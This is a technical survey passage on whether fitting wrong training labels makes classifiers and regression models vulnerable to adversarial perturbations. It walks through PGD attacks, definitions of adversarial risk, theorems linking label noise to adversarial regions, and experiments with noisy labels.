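# Label noise, memorization and interpolation as causes of adversarial vulnerability

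## Wrong labels, exact fitting and adversarial examples: the background

A classifier sorts inputs into categories. In supervised machine learning, it learns to do this from labeled examples, such as photographs that people have marked "cat" or "dog". Some labels are wrong because people confuse similar animals, click the wrong button or guess at a blurry picture. The label noise rate, η, is the fraction of training labels that are wrong. Modern neural networks have enough adjustable parameters to reproduce every label in the training set, including the wrong ones. They can also misclassify an image they had classified correctly after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers study whether fitting wrong labels is connected to this weakness, which is called adversarial vulnerability. If a network has learned to label one particular dog as a cat, an attacker may be able to make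 small changes to pictures of other dogs that cause the same error. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers and from linear and kernel models, which are simple enough to analyze mathematically.

### Adversarial examples, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. Researchers define "slightly" by choosing a norm to measure the change and a perturbation budget ρ, the largest change allowed. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than ρ. Under the ℓ2 norm, the straight-line distance between the original and altered images may not exceed ρ.

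Random changes of this size rarely do harm, so attackers search for a bad one. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or the PGD attack, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write for the ℓ∞ norm as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{B_\rho(x)}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

Here L is the model's loss (how badly it does on the label y), θ is its weights, and B_ρ(x) is the set of inputs within ρ of the original x. Each step moves every pixel by α in the direction that should raise the loss. If the result is outside B_ρ(x), the projection Π moves it to the nearest point inside. PGD can miss harmful changes, so the error it produces is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Mądry and colleagues restarted the search from up to 100,000 random points around an image and kept reaching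 similar loss values, which is some evidence that the bound is close to the worst that gradient-based attacks can do.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a defense. The trainer looks for weights that do well on the worst allowed version of each example:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\rho} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In practice, PGD approximates the inner maximum, and ordinary training on the perturbed inputs carries out the outer minimization. Mądry and colleagues used this method to reach more than 89% accuracy against their strongest attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes.

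### Standard risk and adversarial risk

Let μ be the distribution that inputs come from, f the trained classifier and f* the true classifier, the rule that always gives the correct label. Standard risk is the chance of an error on a fresh input that nobody has tampered with:

$$\mathcal{R}(f) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[f(x)\neq f^*(x)\right].$$

Adversarial risk is the chance that some allowed change causes an error. Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise*, define it as

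$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f) = \Pr_{x\sim\mu}\left[\exists z\in B_\rho(x):\; f(z)\neq f^*(x)\right].$$

Standard risk and adversarial risk are equal when the adversary's budget is zero, but even a modest budget can make them very different. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, and the correct label is 0 everywhere. A classifier has fitted ten wrong labels, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, by predicting 1 within 0.0005 of each of these points and 0 elsewhere. Its standard risk is 1%. But an adversary with a budget of 0.05 can move any input to a point where the classifier predicts 1, so the classifier's adversarial risk is 100%.

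Papers differ on which label they count as correct. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) compares the prediction with the observed label y instead of f*(x). This makes no difference in its main theorem on label noise, because only the training set has flipped labels. It does matter when the test set contains mislabeled images, because a classifier that gets one of them right is counted as wrong, and even f* has some risk. From here on, adversarial risk means risk against the true classifier, although experiments on benchmark images can only use the test labels as a stand-in.

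The formula compares the answer at the perturbed point z with the true label of the original point x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, prefer to compare it with the true label of z, because a large enough change could turn one class into another, and then a changed answer is not a mistake. But labels for perturbed points are usually unavailable, as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes. The two definitions agree whenever no allowed change alters the true label. For images, researchers try to ensure this by keeping the allowed changes small.

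In regression the output is a number, and squared error takes the place of a count of mistakes. For a linear model with true weights θ and fitted weights θ̂, Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, use

$$\mathcal{R} = \mathbb{E}\left[(x^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta)^2\right], \qquad \mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\rho}\left((x+\delta)^\top\hat\theta - x^\top\theta\right)^2\right],$$

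where the averages run over fresh inputs, the noise in the training labels and a random choice of signs for the true weights. Both formulas measure the distance from the true function, so noise in test data does not enter.

### Exact fitting and the random-label experiments

Interpolation, or exact fitting, means training a model until it reproduces every training label, so that f(x_i) = y_i for every example i. Statisticians long distrusted it because a model that fits every label learns any wrong labels along with the underlying pattern. In *Overfitting or perfect fitting?* (2018), Belkin, Hsu and Mitra cite a textbook that dismisses a procedure because its result may interpolate the data and "hence is not a reasonable estimate".

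Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) challenged this view in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every training label in CIFAR-10 with one drawn at random, which left no relationship between images and labels to learn, and trained standard networks without changing the training settings. A network of about 1.65 million parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images. It scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing among ten classes would give. The same network trained on the true labels also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on the test. Neither run used regularization, a set of techniques that discourage overfitting. On ImageNet, a far larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.20% of the random labels without regularization and about 90% with it.

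*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this was a puzzle for learning theory. Networks can fit random labels, which they could not do if they were in effect limited to simple rules despite their many parameters. Such a limit therefore cannot explain their good test results.

The intermediate experiments are more relevant to wrong labels. Zhang and colleagues gave each CIFAR-10 label a probability p of being replaced by a random class. A random class is correct one time in ten, so the noise rate η is 0.9p. The networks fitted the training set perfectly at every value of p, while test error rose steadily toward 90%, the error rate of random guessing. The surprise was that networks could fit all of the noise and still make good use of the remaining signal. Paleka and Sanyal describe the finding as memorization of large amounts of label noise without increased test error,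 which is too generous because test error did increase.

Benign overfitting occurs when a model fits noisy training data exactly and its standard risk still comes close to the best possible. The term comes from work by Peter Bartlett and colleagues on linear regression. Hao and Zhang name two ingredients, a helpful inductive bias and data that suit it. An inductive bias means that the model class and training method lead to some fitting functions rather than others. In linear regression, the usual example is the minimum-norm interpolator, which has the smallest weights of all linear models that fit the data exactly. The linear theory states the requirement on the data as formal conditions.

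An example from Belkin and colleagues shows that a classifier can fit a wrong label exactly with almost no increase in standard risk. In the example, a simplex, the d-dimensional version of a triangle, has a training point at each of its d + 1 corners. The correct label is 0 everywhere, but one corner is mislabeled 1. A rule that copies the nearest training label predicts 1 on roughly 1/d of the simplex, while a rule that interpolates linearly between the corners and then rounds predicts 1 on only 1/2^d of it. In ten dimensions, these fractions are about a tenth and less than a thousandth. But both rules still misclassify the mislabeled corner, and adversarial risk depends on how many inputs lie within ρ of it.

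Not every network in use fits its training data exactly. In *Fit without fear*, a survey of deep learning theory, Belkin (2021) points out that engineers typically stop training once the loss on held-out data stops falling, and that this works as a kind of regularization. Theorems about exact fitting only approximately describe networks trained this way.

### Which examples a model has to memorize

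A model that fits its training set exactly gets every example in it right, but it would have got many of them right anyway. The memorization score separates the two cases. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, define it for example i as

$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A},S,i) = \Pr_{h\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S)}\left[h(x_i)=y_i\right] - \Pr_{h\leftarrow\mathcal{A}(S^{\setminus i})}\left[h(x_i)=y_i\right],$$

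where 𝒜 is the training procedure, S the training set, S^{∖i} the same set without example i, and h a model that training produces. The probabilities reflect the randomness of training, such as the random starting weights. A score near 0 means that the rest of the data was enough to predict the label. A score near 1 means that the model gets the example right only because it saw it.

Computing this directly for a set of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 for each smaller dataset, each on a random 70% of the training data. For each example, they compared the models trained on it with those that were not. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more.

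The training examples a model fits can be ordinary, atypical or mislabeled. Ordinary examples look like the rest of their class and have low memorization scores. Atypical examples have a correct label but look unlike most of their class, such as a dog of a rare breed in an odd pose, and they usually score high. Mislabeled examples usually score high too, because the other training examples support a different label. Feldman and Zhang found both atypical and mislabeled images among those with high scores.

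The memorization score does not distinguish a rare dog from a cat labeled "dog". Fitting the rare dog helps the model with similar dogs in the test set, while fitting the mislabeled cat can only cause errors on similar images. Removing the highest-scoring 32% of ImageNet lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, against 2.6 for a random set of the same size, so memorized examples as a group help more than average. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) criticizes existing frameworks for grouping atypical and noisy examples together. The criticism is fair and directly relevant to robustness, where one would like to keep the atypical examples and discard the noisy ones.

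The distribution of wrong labels also matters. Uniform label noise gives every training label the same chance η of being wrong. Most theorems and experiments use it because it is easy to analyze and to inject into a clean dataset. Human label noise consists of the mistakes that annotators make, which are more common on unusual examples. Paleka and Sanyal found that, in a version of CIFAR-10 relabeled by human annotators, the images that the annotators got wrong had higher memorization scores, on average, than their classes as a whole.

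### Three positions on the cause

Belkin, Hsu and Mitra made an early argument that exactly fitting data with any label noise inevitably produces adversarial examples. Sanyal and colleagues, and then Paleka and Sanyal, developed this view with further theorems and with experiments. Hao and Zhang hold that fitting noisy data exactly reduces robustness even when the true function is robust and the overfitting is benign as measured by standard risk, which does not capture the loss of robustness. A third position is that vulnerability does not require wrong labels. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute it to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. A classifier trained only for accuracy will use these patterns. Others who take this position point to training methods that favor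 overly simple decision boundaries. Proponents of different views accept that there may be more than one cause. Sanyal and colleagues say that label noise is not the sole cause and name the bias toward simple boundaries as another, while Ilyas and colleagues leave room for other causes in a footnote. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) report evidence for two kinds of adversarial example, one that exploits fragile but predictive features and one that exploits weaknesses specific to a single trained model. By 2021, Belkin also thought it plausible that several mathematical effects combine to cause adversarial vulnerability.

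## The case that fitted label noise creates adversarial regions: the theorems

In the earlier example on the interval from 0 to 1, ten evenly spaced wrong labels put every input close enough to an error for the adversary to reach it. Real wrong labels are not evenly spaced, but with enough training data, most inputs still have a mislabeled training point within the perturbation budget. A classifier that fits the training set exactly is wrong at that point, however accurate it is elsewhere. Several theorems make this argument precise, under different assumptions about the data and with different requirements for how much of it there must be.

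### Errors close to every input

Belkin and colleagues proved an early version for two classes. Inputs come from a distribution μ with positive density throughout a closed and bounded region Ω. At each point of Ω, f* gives the more likely label, and the other label counts as wrong. The noise rate can vary across Ω but is never zero.

Let f_n be a classifier that fits n such examples exactly. Suppose also that it is consistent, which means that its chance of disagreeing with f* on a fresh input tends to zero as n grows. Its errors form the set

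$$A_n = \{x\in\Omega : f_n(x)\neq f^*(x)\}.$$

Consistency means that the total probability of the errors, μ(A_n), tends to zero. The theorem shows that the errors also become dense in Ω: for any distance ε, every point of Ω is very probably within 2ε of A_n once n is large enough.

The proof covers Ω with finitely many balls of radius ε. Each ball has a positive chance of receiving a training example with a wrong label, so with enough examples every ball very probably contains one. The classifier reproduces that label, which puts the training input in A_n. Every point of Ω shares a ball with such an input, so it is at most 2ε from A_n. Consistency only ensures that the set of errors has very small probability. The proof doesn't use it, so the errors of a poor interpolating classifier become dense too.

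Belkin later compared the small regions around mislabeled points, where the classifier is wrong, to raisins in bread. They are spread throughout the loaf but take up almost none of its volume. A random change to an input almost never lands in one, but a deliberate search can find one. Belkin and colleagues point out that neural networks behave this way.

The theorem matches the behavior of neural networks less closely than it appears to. The proof shows only that the classifier is wrong at the mislabeled training points and sets no lower limit on the size of the region of error around each one. If a classifier were wrong only at isolated points, its loss would have no slope for a gradient-based attack to follow to them. PGD succeeds easily against real networks, so their regions of error must be much wider than the theorem requires or must have some other source.

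A similar result holds in regression. An interpolating function can approach the true function on average, but its largest error cannot in general shrink to zero, because the function passes through every noisy value. Belkin and colleagues also cite the Hilbert kernel estimate, an interpolating method whose prediction at any fixed point almost surely fails to converge as data accumulate, even when the true function is constant.

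### How many labels decide a prediction

The k-nearest-neighbor rule classifies an input by a majority vote among the k closest training examples, and with k = 1 it fits the training set exactly. Its robustness radius at an input is the distance to the closest point that it labels differently. *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, 2017) proves that for any fixed k, not only k = 1, this radius shrinks to zero as the training set grows, wherever both labels have some chance of appearing and that chance varies continuously.

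The rule can still be fairly accurate. With k = 1, its error on noisy test labels tends to a limit of at most 2R(1 − R), where R is the lowest error any classifier could reach. If R is 5%, the bound is 9.5%.

The result covers k = 3, even though a vote among three neighbors can overrule a single wrong label and so does not fit the training set exactly. At a noise rate of 5%, at least two of any three neighbors have wrong labels with probability 0.7%. Given enough data, such a cluster appears within any given distance of any input. Using three neighbors instead of one increases the amount of data needed for this to happen but does not prevent it.

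The problem goes away if k grows fast enough. Wang and colleagues show that when k is at least of the order of √(dn log n), where d is the number of input dimensions and n the number of training examples, the rule becomes as robust as f* in the limit. Each vote then includes so many neighbors that the share of each label is close to its expected value in every neighborhood at once. Ignoring constants, this is about 3,400 neighbors for 100,000 examples in ten dimensions. Wang and colleagues consider such values too high for practical use. Their results suggest that the harm arises when only a few labels determine the prediction somewhere, with exact fitting as the extreme case in which one label is enough.

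### A sample size, given the right balls

Belkin and colleagues proved their theorem for "large enough" n without specifying how large n must be. Sanyal and colleagues gave a number, but they needed two assumptions about the data. Both assumptions concern a finite set ζ of points, each the center of a ball of radius ρ/2, so |ζ| is the number of balls.

The mass assumption is that the balls together hold a substantial share of the probability, and that no ball holds too little of it:

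$$\mu\Big(\bigcup_{s\in\zeta}B_{\rho/2}(s)\Big)\ge c_1,\qquad \mu\big(B_{\rho/2}(s)\big)\ge\frac{c_2}{|\zeta|}\ \text{ for every } s\in\zeta.$$

The single-class assumption is that all points in any one ball have the same true label. Sanyal and colleagues give the example of well-separated classes, each a single round cloud of points.

Now draw m training examples and flip each label with probability η, independently of the others. Their Theorem 1 says that if

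$$m\ \ge\ \frac{|\zeta|}{\eta\,c_2}\log\frac{|\zeta|}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f that fits the training set exactly has adversarial risk

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f)\ \ge\ c_1.$$

(The original has balls of radius ρ and a budget of 2ρ. Halving both changes nothing and matches the notation of the later theorem.)

The proof starts with a single ball. A training example falls in it and has its label flipped with probability at least c₂η/|ζ|. The chance that none of the m examples does so is therefore at most exp(−c₂ηm/|ζ|), which the condition on m keeps below δ/|ζ|. By the union bound, the chance that at least one ball lacks a flipped label is no more than the sum of these chances over all the balls, which is below δ. If every ball contains a mislabeled training point, the adversary can move any input in a ball onto the one in that ball, because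 two points in a ball of radius ρ/2 are at most ρ apart. The classifier gives the flipped label there, and because the ball has a single class, this label is wrong for the original input as well.

### Ten balls and a thousand examples

Suppose inputs fall in ten separate balls of radius ρ/2. Each ball holds a tenth of the probability, spread evenly, and belongs to a single class. The training set has 1,000 examples, and each label has a 5% chance of being wrong, so about 50 are wrong.

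A given example falls in a given ball with a flipped label with probability 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. The chance that none of the 1,000 examples does is

$$(1-0.005)^{1000}\approx 0.007.$$

Ten such chances add up to about 0.067. All ten balls therefore contain a flipped label with probability at least 0.93.

To show that mislabeled points can be the only source of vulnerability, Sanyal and colleagues describe a classifier that agrees with the true one everywhere except at the flipped training points, where it gives the flipped label. Its standard risk is zero, because a fresh input has no chance of landing exactly on one of about 50 points. But if every ball contains a flipped label, its adversarial risk is one. For 95% confidence, the theorem's condition requires about 1,060 examples, almost the same as the direct calculation.

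Adversarial error falls as the noise rate falls, but slowly. At a noise rate of 1%, a given ball has a 0.37 probability of containing no mislabeled training point, so on average the adversary can still cause an error on 63% of inputs.

A different classifier shows that the vulnerability comes from fitting the noisy labels, not just from having them in the data. This classifier gives each ball the majority label of the training examples in it. Each ball receives about 100 examples, of which about five have flipped labels, so the majority label is almost certainly correct. If balls of different classes are more than 2ρ apart, the classifier can extend each ball's label to every point within ρ of it. Its adversarial risk is then zero, although it disagrees with the roughly 50 training labels that were flipped.

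Sanyal and colleagues prove a theorem with the same contrast, but between classifiers from two different families. The inputs lie in short intervals around certain whole numbers. An input's true label depends on whether a hidden subset of the binary digits of the nearest whole number contains an odd number of ones. The first family consists of parity rules like this one. Each gives a whole interval the same label, so it cannot fit a flipped label inside one. Given enough data, the parity rule with the fewest training errors very probably has zero standard risk, and zero adversarial risk for budgets below 1/4. The second family consists of rules that predict 1 on some collection of intervals and 0 elsewhere. These rules can fit every training label, and some that do so have zero standard risk, but all that do so have an adversarial risk of at least 0.1.

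### A theorem without the special balls

Paleka and Sanyal call both assumptions of Theorem 1 extremely strong, and their own theorem requires neither. They see no clear reason why suitable balls should exist in real data, even in MNIST or CIFAR-10, and they report some evidence against the single-class assumption.

Choose any closed and bounded set 𝒞 of inputs with positive probability μ(𝒞). Let N be its covering number, the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that together cover it. Each training label is again wrong with probability η, independently of the others. Theorem 2 of Paleka and Sanyal says that if

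$$m\ \ge\ \frac{8N}{\mu(\mathcal{C})\,\eta}\log\frac{2N}{\delta},$$

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier f that fits the training set exactly has adversarial risk

$$\mathcal{R}_{\mathrm{Adv},\rho}(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac14\,\mu(\mathcal{C}).$$

If all the inputs lie in a bounded region, 𝒞 can be that entire region, so μ(𝒞) = 1. By the paper's Corollary 3, the adversarial risk is then at least 1/4 with at least (8N/η) log(2N/δ) training examples.

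The proof first restricts attention to 𝒞₀, the part of 𝒞 with the more common true label, say 0. 𝒞₀ has at least half the probability of 𝒞, so on average at least μ(𝒞)m/2 training inputs fall in it. A standard tail bound shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ/2, at least m₀ = μ(𝒞)m/4 training inputs fall in 𝒞₀.

The N balls that cover 𝒞 also cover 𝒞₀, but some may hold so little of its probability that no training example lands in them. Paleka and Sanyal therefore drop every ball that holds less than 1/(2N) of the probability of 𝒞₀. There are at most N of these, so together they hold less than half of that probability, and the remaining balls hold at least half.

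Each remaining ball must then receive a flipped label. A training input from 𝒞₀ lands in a given remaining ball and has a flipped label with probability at least η/(2N). The chance that this happens for none of the m₀ inputs is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta}{2N}\Big)^{m_0}\le \exp\Big(-\frac{\eta\,m_0}{2N}\Big)=\exp\Big(-\frac{\eta\,\mu(\mathcal{C})\,m}{8N}\Big)\le\frac{\delta}{2N}.$$

The last inequality is the condition on the sample size. By the union bound over at most N balls, the chance that at least one remaining ball lacks a flipped label is at most δ/2. Adding the δ/2 from the tail bound gives a total failure probability of at most δ.

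If nothing fails, every remaining ball contains a class-0 training input labeled 1, and f predicts 1 on that input. Any class-0 input in the same ball is within ρ of it, so the adversary can cause an error. These inputs make up at least half of 𝒞₀, and 𝒞₀ makes up at least half of 𝒞, which gives the quarter in the theorem.

The single-class assumption is no longer necessary because the proof compares class-0 inputs only with mislabeled class-0 training points, so the ball can also contain class-1 inputs. Dropping the sparse balls makes the mass assumption unnecessary too.

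### What the generality costs

In the ten-ball example (N = 10), with δ = 0.05, Theorem 2 requires about 4,800 examples at a noise rate of 10%. At the example's own rate of 5%, it requires about 9,600, nine times as many as Theorem 1, and guarantees an adversarial risk of only 1/4, compared with 1 for Theorem 1. Most of the difference in sample size comes from the factor of 8. Working with one class, using the tail bound, and allowing balls with only half the average mass each contribute a factor of 2.

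With 1,000 examples, Theorem 2 guarantees nothing, although a direct calculation shows that the adversary very probably succeeds on every input. The condition on m is sufficient for high adversarial risk but not necessary, so a classifier may still be vulnerable when its training set is too small for the theorem to apply.

Paleka and Sanyal describe their guarantee as slightly stronger than the earlier one. Its sample size scales better, because μ(𝒞) replaces the smaller number c₂, but its guarantee on the risk is not stronger. The advantage appears when the balls hold unequal probability. Suppose that one of the ten holds only 0.1% of the probability and the other nine share the rest equally. If all ten balls are in ζ, Theorem 1 requires about 106,000 examples, because even the sparse ball must contain a flipped label. Theorem 2 still requires 9,600. Someone who knew about the sparse ball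 could leave it out of ζ, and Theorem 1 would then need only about 940 examples to guarantee a risk of 0.999. Paleka and Sanyal's proof leaves out such balls automatically, so nobody has to identify them in advance.

The set 𝒞 can also be varied. A larger set raises the guaranteed risk but usually raises the covering number too. In an example from Paleka and Sanyal, a share r of the inputs falls in a small corner cube of side ρ, and the rest spread evenly over the unit cube [0, 1]^d. A single ball covers the corner under the ℓ∞ norm. With r = 0.2, ρ = 0.1, ten dimensions, 5% noise and δ = 0.05, choosing the corner as 𝒞 guarantees an adversarial risk of 0.05 from about 3,000 examples. Choosing the whole cube raises the guarantee to 0.25 but requires more than 40 trillion examples. The theorems therefore guarantee adversarial risk from far fewer examples when data bunch together than when they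 spread out.

Even the true classifier has adversarial risk near a boundary between classes, because the adversary can push an input across it. Paleka and Sanyal point out that one can leave such a region out of 𝒞 and add its risk to the bound.

### Regression and loose fitting

Classification theorems treat a label as right or wrong, and a classifier either fits it or does not. A regression model can fit its training outputs more or less closely, so we can ask how close the fit must be before it harms robustness. Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, answer this for training outputs Y_i = f*(X_i) + ξ_i, where f* is a smooth function and ξ_i is normally distributed noise with variance σ². The inputs fill the unit cube in d dimensions without large gaps or concentrations. A model fits to within a tolerance t if each of its predictions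 on the training inputs is within t of the training output, so t = 0 means exact fitting.

For any model that fits to within t, whatever its type, Peng and Yang show that the worst-case adversarial risk over smooth functions f* is at least of the order of

$$\rho^{2\min(1,\beta)}+n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}+\int \mathbb{E}\max_{i:\,X_i\in B_\rho(x)}\big(|\xi_i|-t\big)_+^2\,dx.$$

Here β measures the smoothness of f*, and (u)₊ is u when u is positive and 0 otherwise. The first two terms apply to every estimator, including those that fit no noise. The integral is the extra error from interpolation. For example, suppose the true function is zero everywhere. A model with t = 0 then outputs the noise ξ_i at each training input, and the adversary moves x to whichever training input within reach has the largest noise. The argument is the same as in classification, except that the harm depends on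 the size of the noise.

The number of training inputs within the adversary's reach is on the order of nρ^d. When nρ^d is small, exact fitting increases the adversarial risk by about that order. When it is 1 or more, the adversarial risk no longer tends to zero. When it exceeds a multiple of log n, the risk grows like log(nρ^d), because the largest of many noise values grows with their number. A model that always predicted zero would eventually do better. More data therefore makes exact fitting worse for a fixed ρ, an effect that Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size.

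Fitting the labels loosely avoids the added risk, but only if the fit is very loose. A tolerance above a certain multiple of √(log n) returns the risk to the best possible order. The largest of n noise values grows at roughly the same rate, so a model with this tolerance can leave practically all of the noise unfitted. If the tolerance grows more slowly, as a smaller power of log n, and nρ^d is at least about 1, the risk cannot shrink as fast as any fixed power of 1/n.

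Peng and Yang's one-dimensional simulations agree with the theory. On one of their test functions with 80 training points, a standard smoothing method had a median error of 0.072 without an adversary, and an interpolating method that is optimal for standard risk had 0.093. With an adversarial budget of 0.05, the errors rose to 0.158 and 0.827. On another function, with a budget of 0.1, increasing the training set from 80 points to 300 lowered the smoothing method's error from 0.191 to 0.121 but raised the interpolating method's from 1.233 to 2.246.

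They also trained a neural network to predict the fuel economy of cars from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and the 1,000th pass through the data, its median standard error rose by 14%, while its error under attack more than doubled, from 1.313 to 3.042. This also fits the theory, but it is weaker evidence because long training changes a network in other ways besides fitting noise.

Peng and Yang draw too broad a conclusion for deep learning when they write that overparameterized networks are fundamentally incapable of robustness against such attacks. Their result covers only networks that fit the training data very closely, with an average squared error below a constant times σ²/n. Even then, the risk fails to converge to zero only when the allowed perturbation is at least about n^(−1/d), the typical spacing between training inputs. For 50,000 examples in ten dimensions, that spacing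 is about 0.34, a third of the full range of each input coordinate. Peng and Yang also note that high dimension weakens the effect.

### Steep functions

Another line of theory concerns how steep a function must be to fit noise. Steepness is measured by the Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input changes. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) consider n training examples with inputs from the unit ball in d dimensions and outputs between −1 and 1, where the average noise variance of the outputs is σ². They prove that, with high probability, any function whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz constant of at least the order of ε·n^(1/d).

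The intuition again comes from the spacing of the training inputs, which are about n^(−1/d) from their neighbors. Noise gives neighboring inputs different outputs, so a function that follows the noise has to change by a fixed amount over that distance. The result applies whenever the training error is below the noise level, even if the fit is not exact, because the error can only get that low if the function has fitted some of the noise. It holds for functions of every kind, so using a larger network does not avoid it.

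For networks with p parameters, Wu and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order √(n/p). Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke had earlier found a stronger bound, √(nd/p), for a special family of input distributions. Both bounds fall as p rises, so they allow large networks to fit noisy data more smoothly than small ones, although the lower bound of n^(1/d) still applies.

That lower bound is very small in high dimensions. For 50,000 examples, n^(1/d) is about 224 in two dimensions, 3 in ten and 1.1 in a hundred. A large Lipschitz constant is also weaker evidence of vulnerability than a large adversarial risk, because a function may be steep only in a small region that few inputs come near.

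### What the guarantees do and do not depend on

The classification theorems hold for every model and training method because their proofs concern only the training set. Once every ball that matters contains a training point with a flipped label, any classifier that reproduces the training labels is vulnerable, whether it is a neural network, a decision tree or a lookup table. Architecture and training can raise the risk above the guaranteed minimum but cannot bring it below.

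The theorems require exact fitting, at least of the wrong labels that the proof relies on, but nearly exact fitting may do nearly as much harm. In the ten-ball example, fitting a random half of the wrong labels has the same effect as halving the noise rate. A given ball then has a 0.08 probability of containing no fitted wrong label, so the adversary still succeeds on 92% of inputs on average. The outcome could be very different if a wrong label's location affected whether the model fitted it. Both theorems also assume uniform label noise. If the wrong labels are concentrated on rare inputs, most balls may contain none.

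The most demanding requirement is a training set that is large relative to the covering number. Under the ℓ∞ norm the covering number of the unit cube is about ρ^(−d), so for inputs that fill the cube, Corollary 3 requires that

$$m\,\eta\,\rho^d\ \ge\ 8\log\frac{2N}{\delta}.$$

If the inputs are spread evenly, the left side is the expected number of wrong labels in a cube of side ρ. It corresponds to nρ^d in Peng and Yang's regression result, which has no η because practically every output contains some noise. Both conditions depend on whether noisy training points lie within the budget of a typical input. Since the budget is less than 1, ρ^d shrinks exponentially with the dimension, and for images Corollary 3 requires a sample far larger than any real training set.

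No sharper proof could remove this exponential dependence without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal show this with inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in d dimensions, a perturbation budget below 1/4 in Euclidean distance, and a true label that depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2. Even with 1.01^d training examples and any noise rate below 1, with high probability some classifier fits every label and has adversarial risk that tends to zero as d grows. Like the classifier in the ten-ball example, it is correct everywhere except at the mislabeled training points. Every input in that example is within reach of such a point, but almost none is on a high-dimensional sphere, where two random points are almost always about √2 apart.

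## Experiments that add wrong labels and measure the damage

In high dimensions, some classifiers fit wrong labels exactly and remain robust. The theorems do not settle whether a network trained in the usual way will be one of them. Researchers have tested this by taking data with mostly correct labels, making some wrong at random, and training networks until they fit the noisy labels. They can raise the noise rate while keeping the images, the network and the training settings the same.

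### Black and white squares

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) trained a network to tell white squares from black ones. Each image had 3,072 pixel values, as many as a CIFAR-10 photograph, ranging from −1 for black to 1 for white. Nakkiran then shifted each value independently by a random amount of at most 0.1 and gave 10% of the images the wrong label.

A simple linear rule solves this task robustly by adding up the pixel values and checking the sign of the total. Every pixel of a white image is at least 0.9, and every pixel of a black one is at most −0.9, so an adversary who changes each pixel by less than 0.9 cannot change any pixel's sign. The rule therefore always gives the true answer, although it disagrees with the wrong labels in the training set.

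Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these images for 20 epochs (passes through the training data). The network then fitted 99.9% of the labels, but a perturbation of 0.01 changed its prediction on almost every test image. That perturbation is a ninetieth of what the linear rule withstands and a tenth of the largest random shift already in the pixels. When Nakkiran stopped training after one epoch, the classifier was robust.

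The experiment needs both the random shifts and the wrong labels. Without the shifts, all white images would be identical, so a network would have to give them all the same answer. It could not fit the wrong labels, and its training accuracy would stop at about 90%. Without the wrong labels, the simple rule would already fit every training image, so the network would not need to learn anything more complicated. Nakkiran suggests that the network learns the correct boundary early on and later loses its robustness because it needs a high Lipschitz constant to fit the wrong labels.

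This steepness alone does not explain a failure at 0.01. About 500 of the white training images are labeled "black". A new white image is practically never within 0.18 of any of them in the ℓ∞ norm, because at least one of the 3,072 pixels almost always differs by more than that. A classifier that was wrong only at the mislabeled training images would therefore fit every label and still withstand perturbations of 0.18. The network's regions of error must extend far beyond the mislabeled images, and the way this network fits wrong labels must account for much of the damage.

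Nakkiran states that both kinds of noise are essential but gives no numerical results for networks trained with only one. Nakkiran also doesn't report accuracy on unperturbed test images, so the experiment with squares shows a severe loss of robustness but not whether the overfitting was otherwise benign. In a published reply, Ilyas and colleagues accepted the experiment as a demonstration that overfitting a finite sample can produce adversarial examples.

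### Two digits with adjustable noise

Sanyal and colleagues measured both standard and adversarial error. They made each example by adding Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every pixel of one of two MNIST images, a 0 and a 1. In the version published in 2021, the variances are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. They drew 4,000 training examples, flipped the labels of a random fraction η, and trained a network with four fully connected layers, aiming for zero training error. They then attacked the network with 400 steps of PGD, using an ℓ∞ budget of 64/255, about a quarter of the range from black to white.

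The training error indicates how much of the noise a network has fitted. A network that gives every image its true label gets all the flipped examples wrong, so its training error equals η. If η is 20% and the training error is only 5%, the network must have fitted at least three quarters of the flipped labels.

At a variance of 0.1, the network failed to fit the flipped labels, and both standard and adversarial error stayed low. At 0.5, it fitted all of them and both errors rose, with adversarial error rising more.

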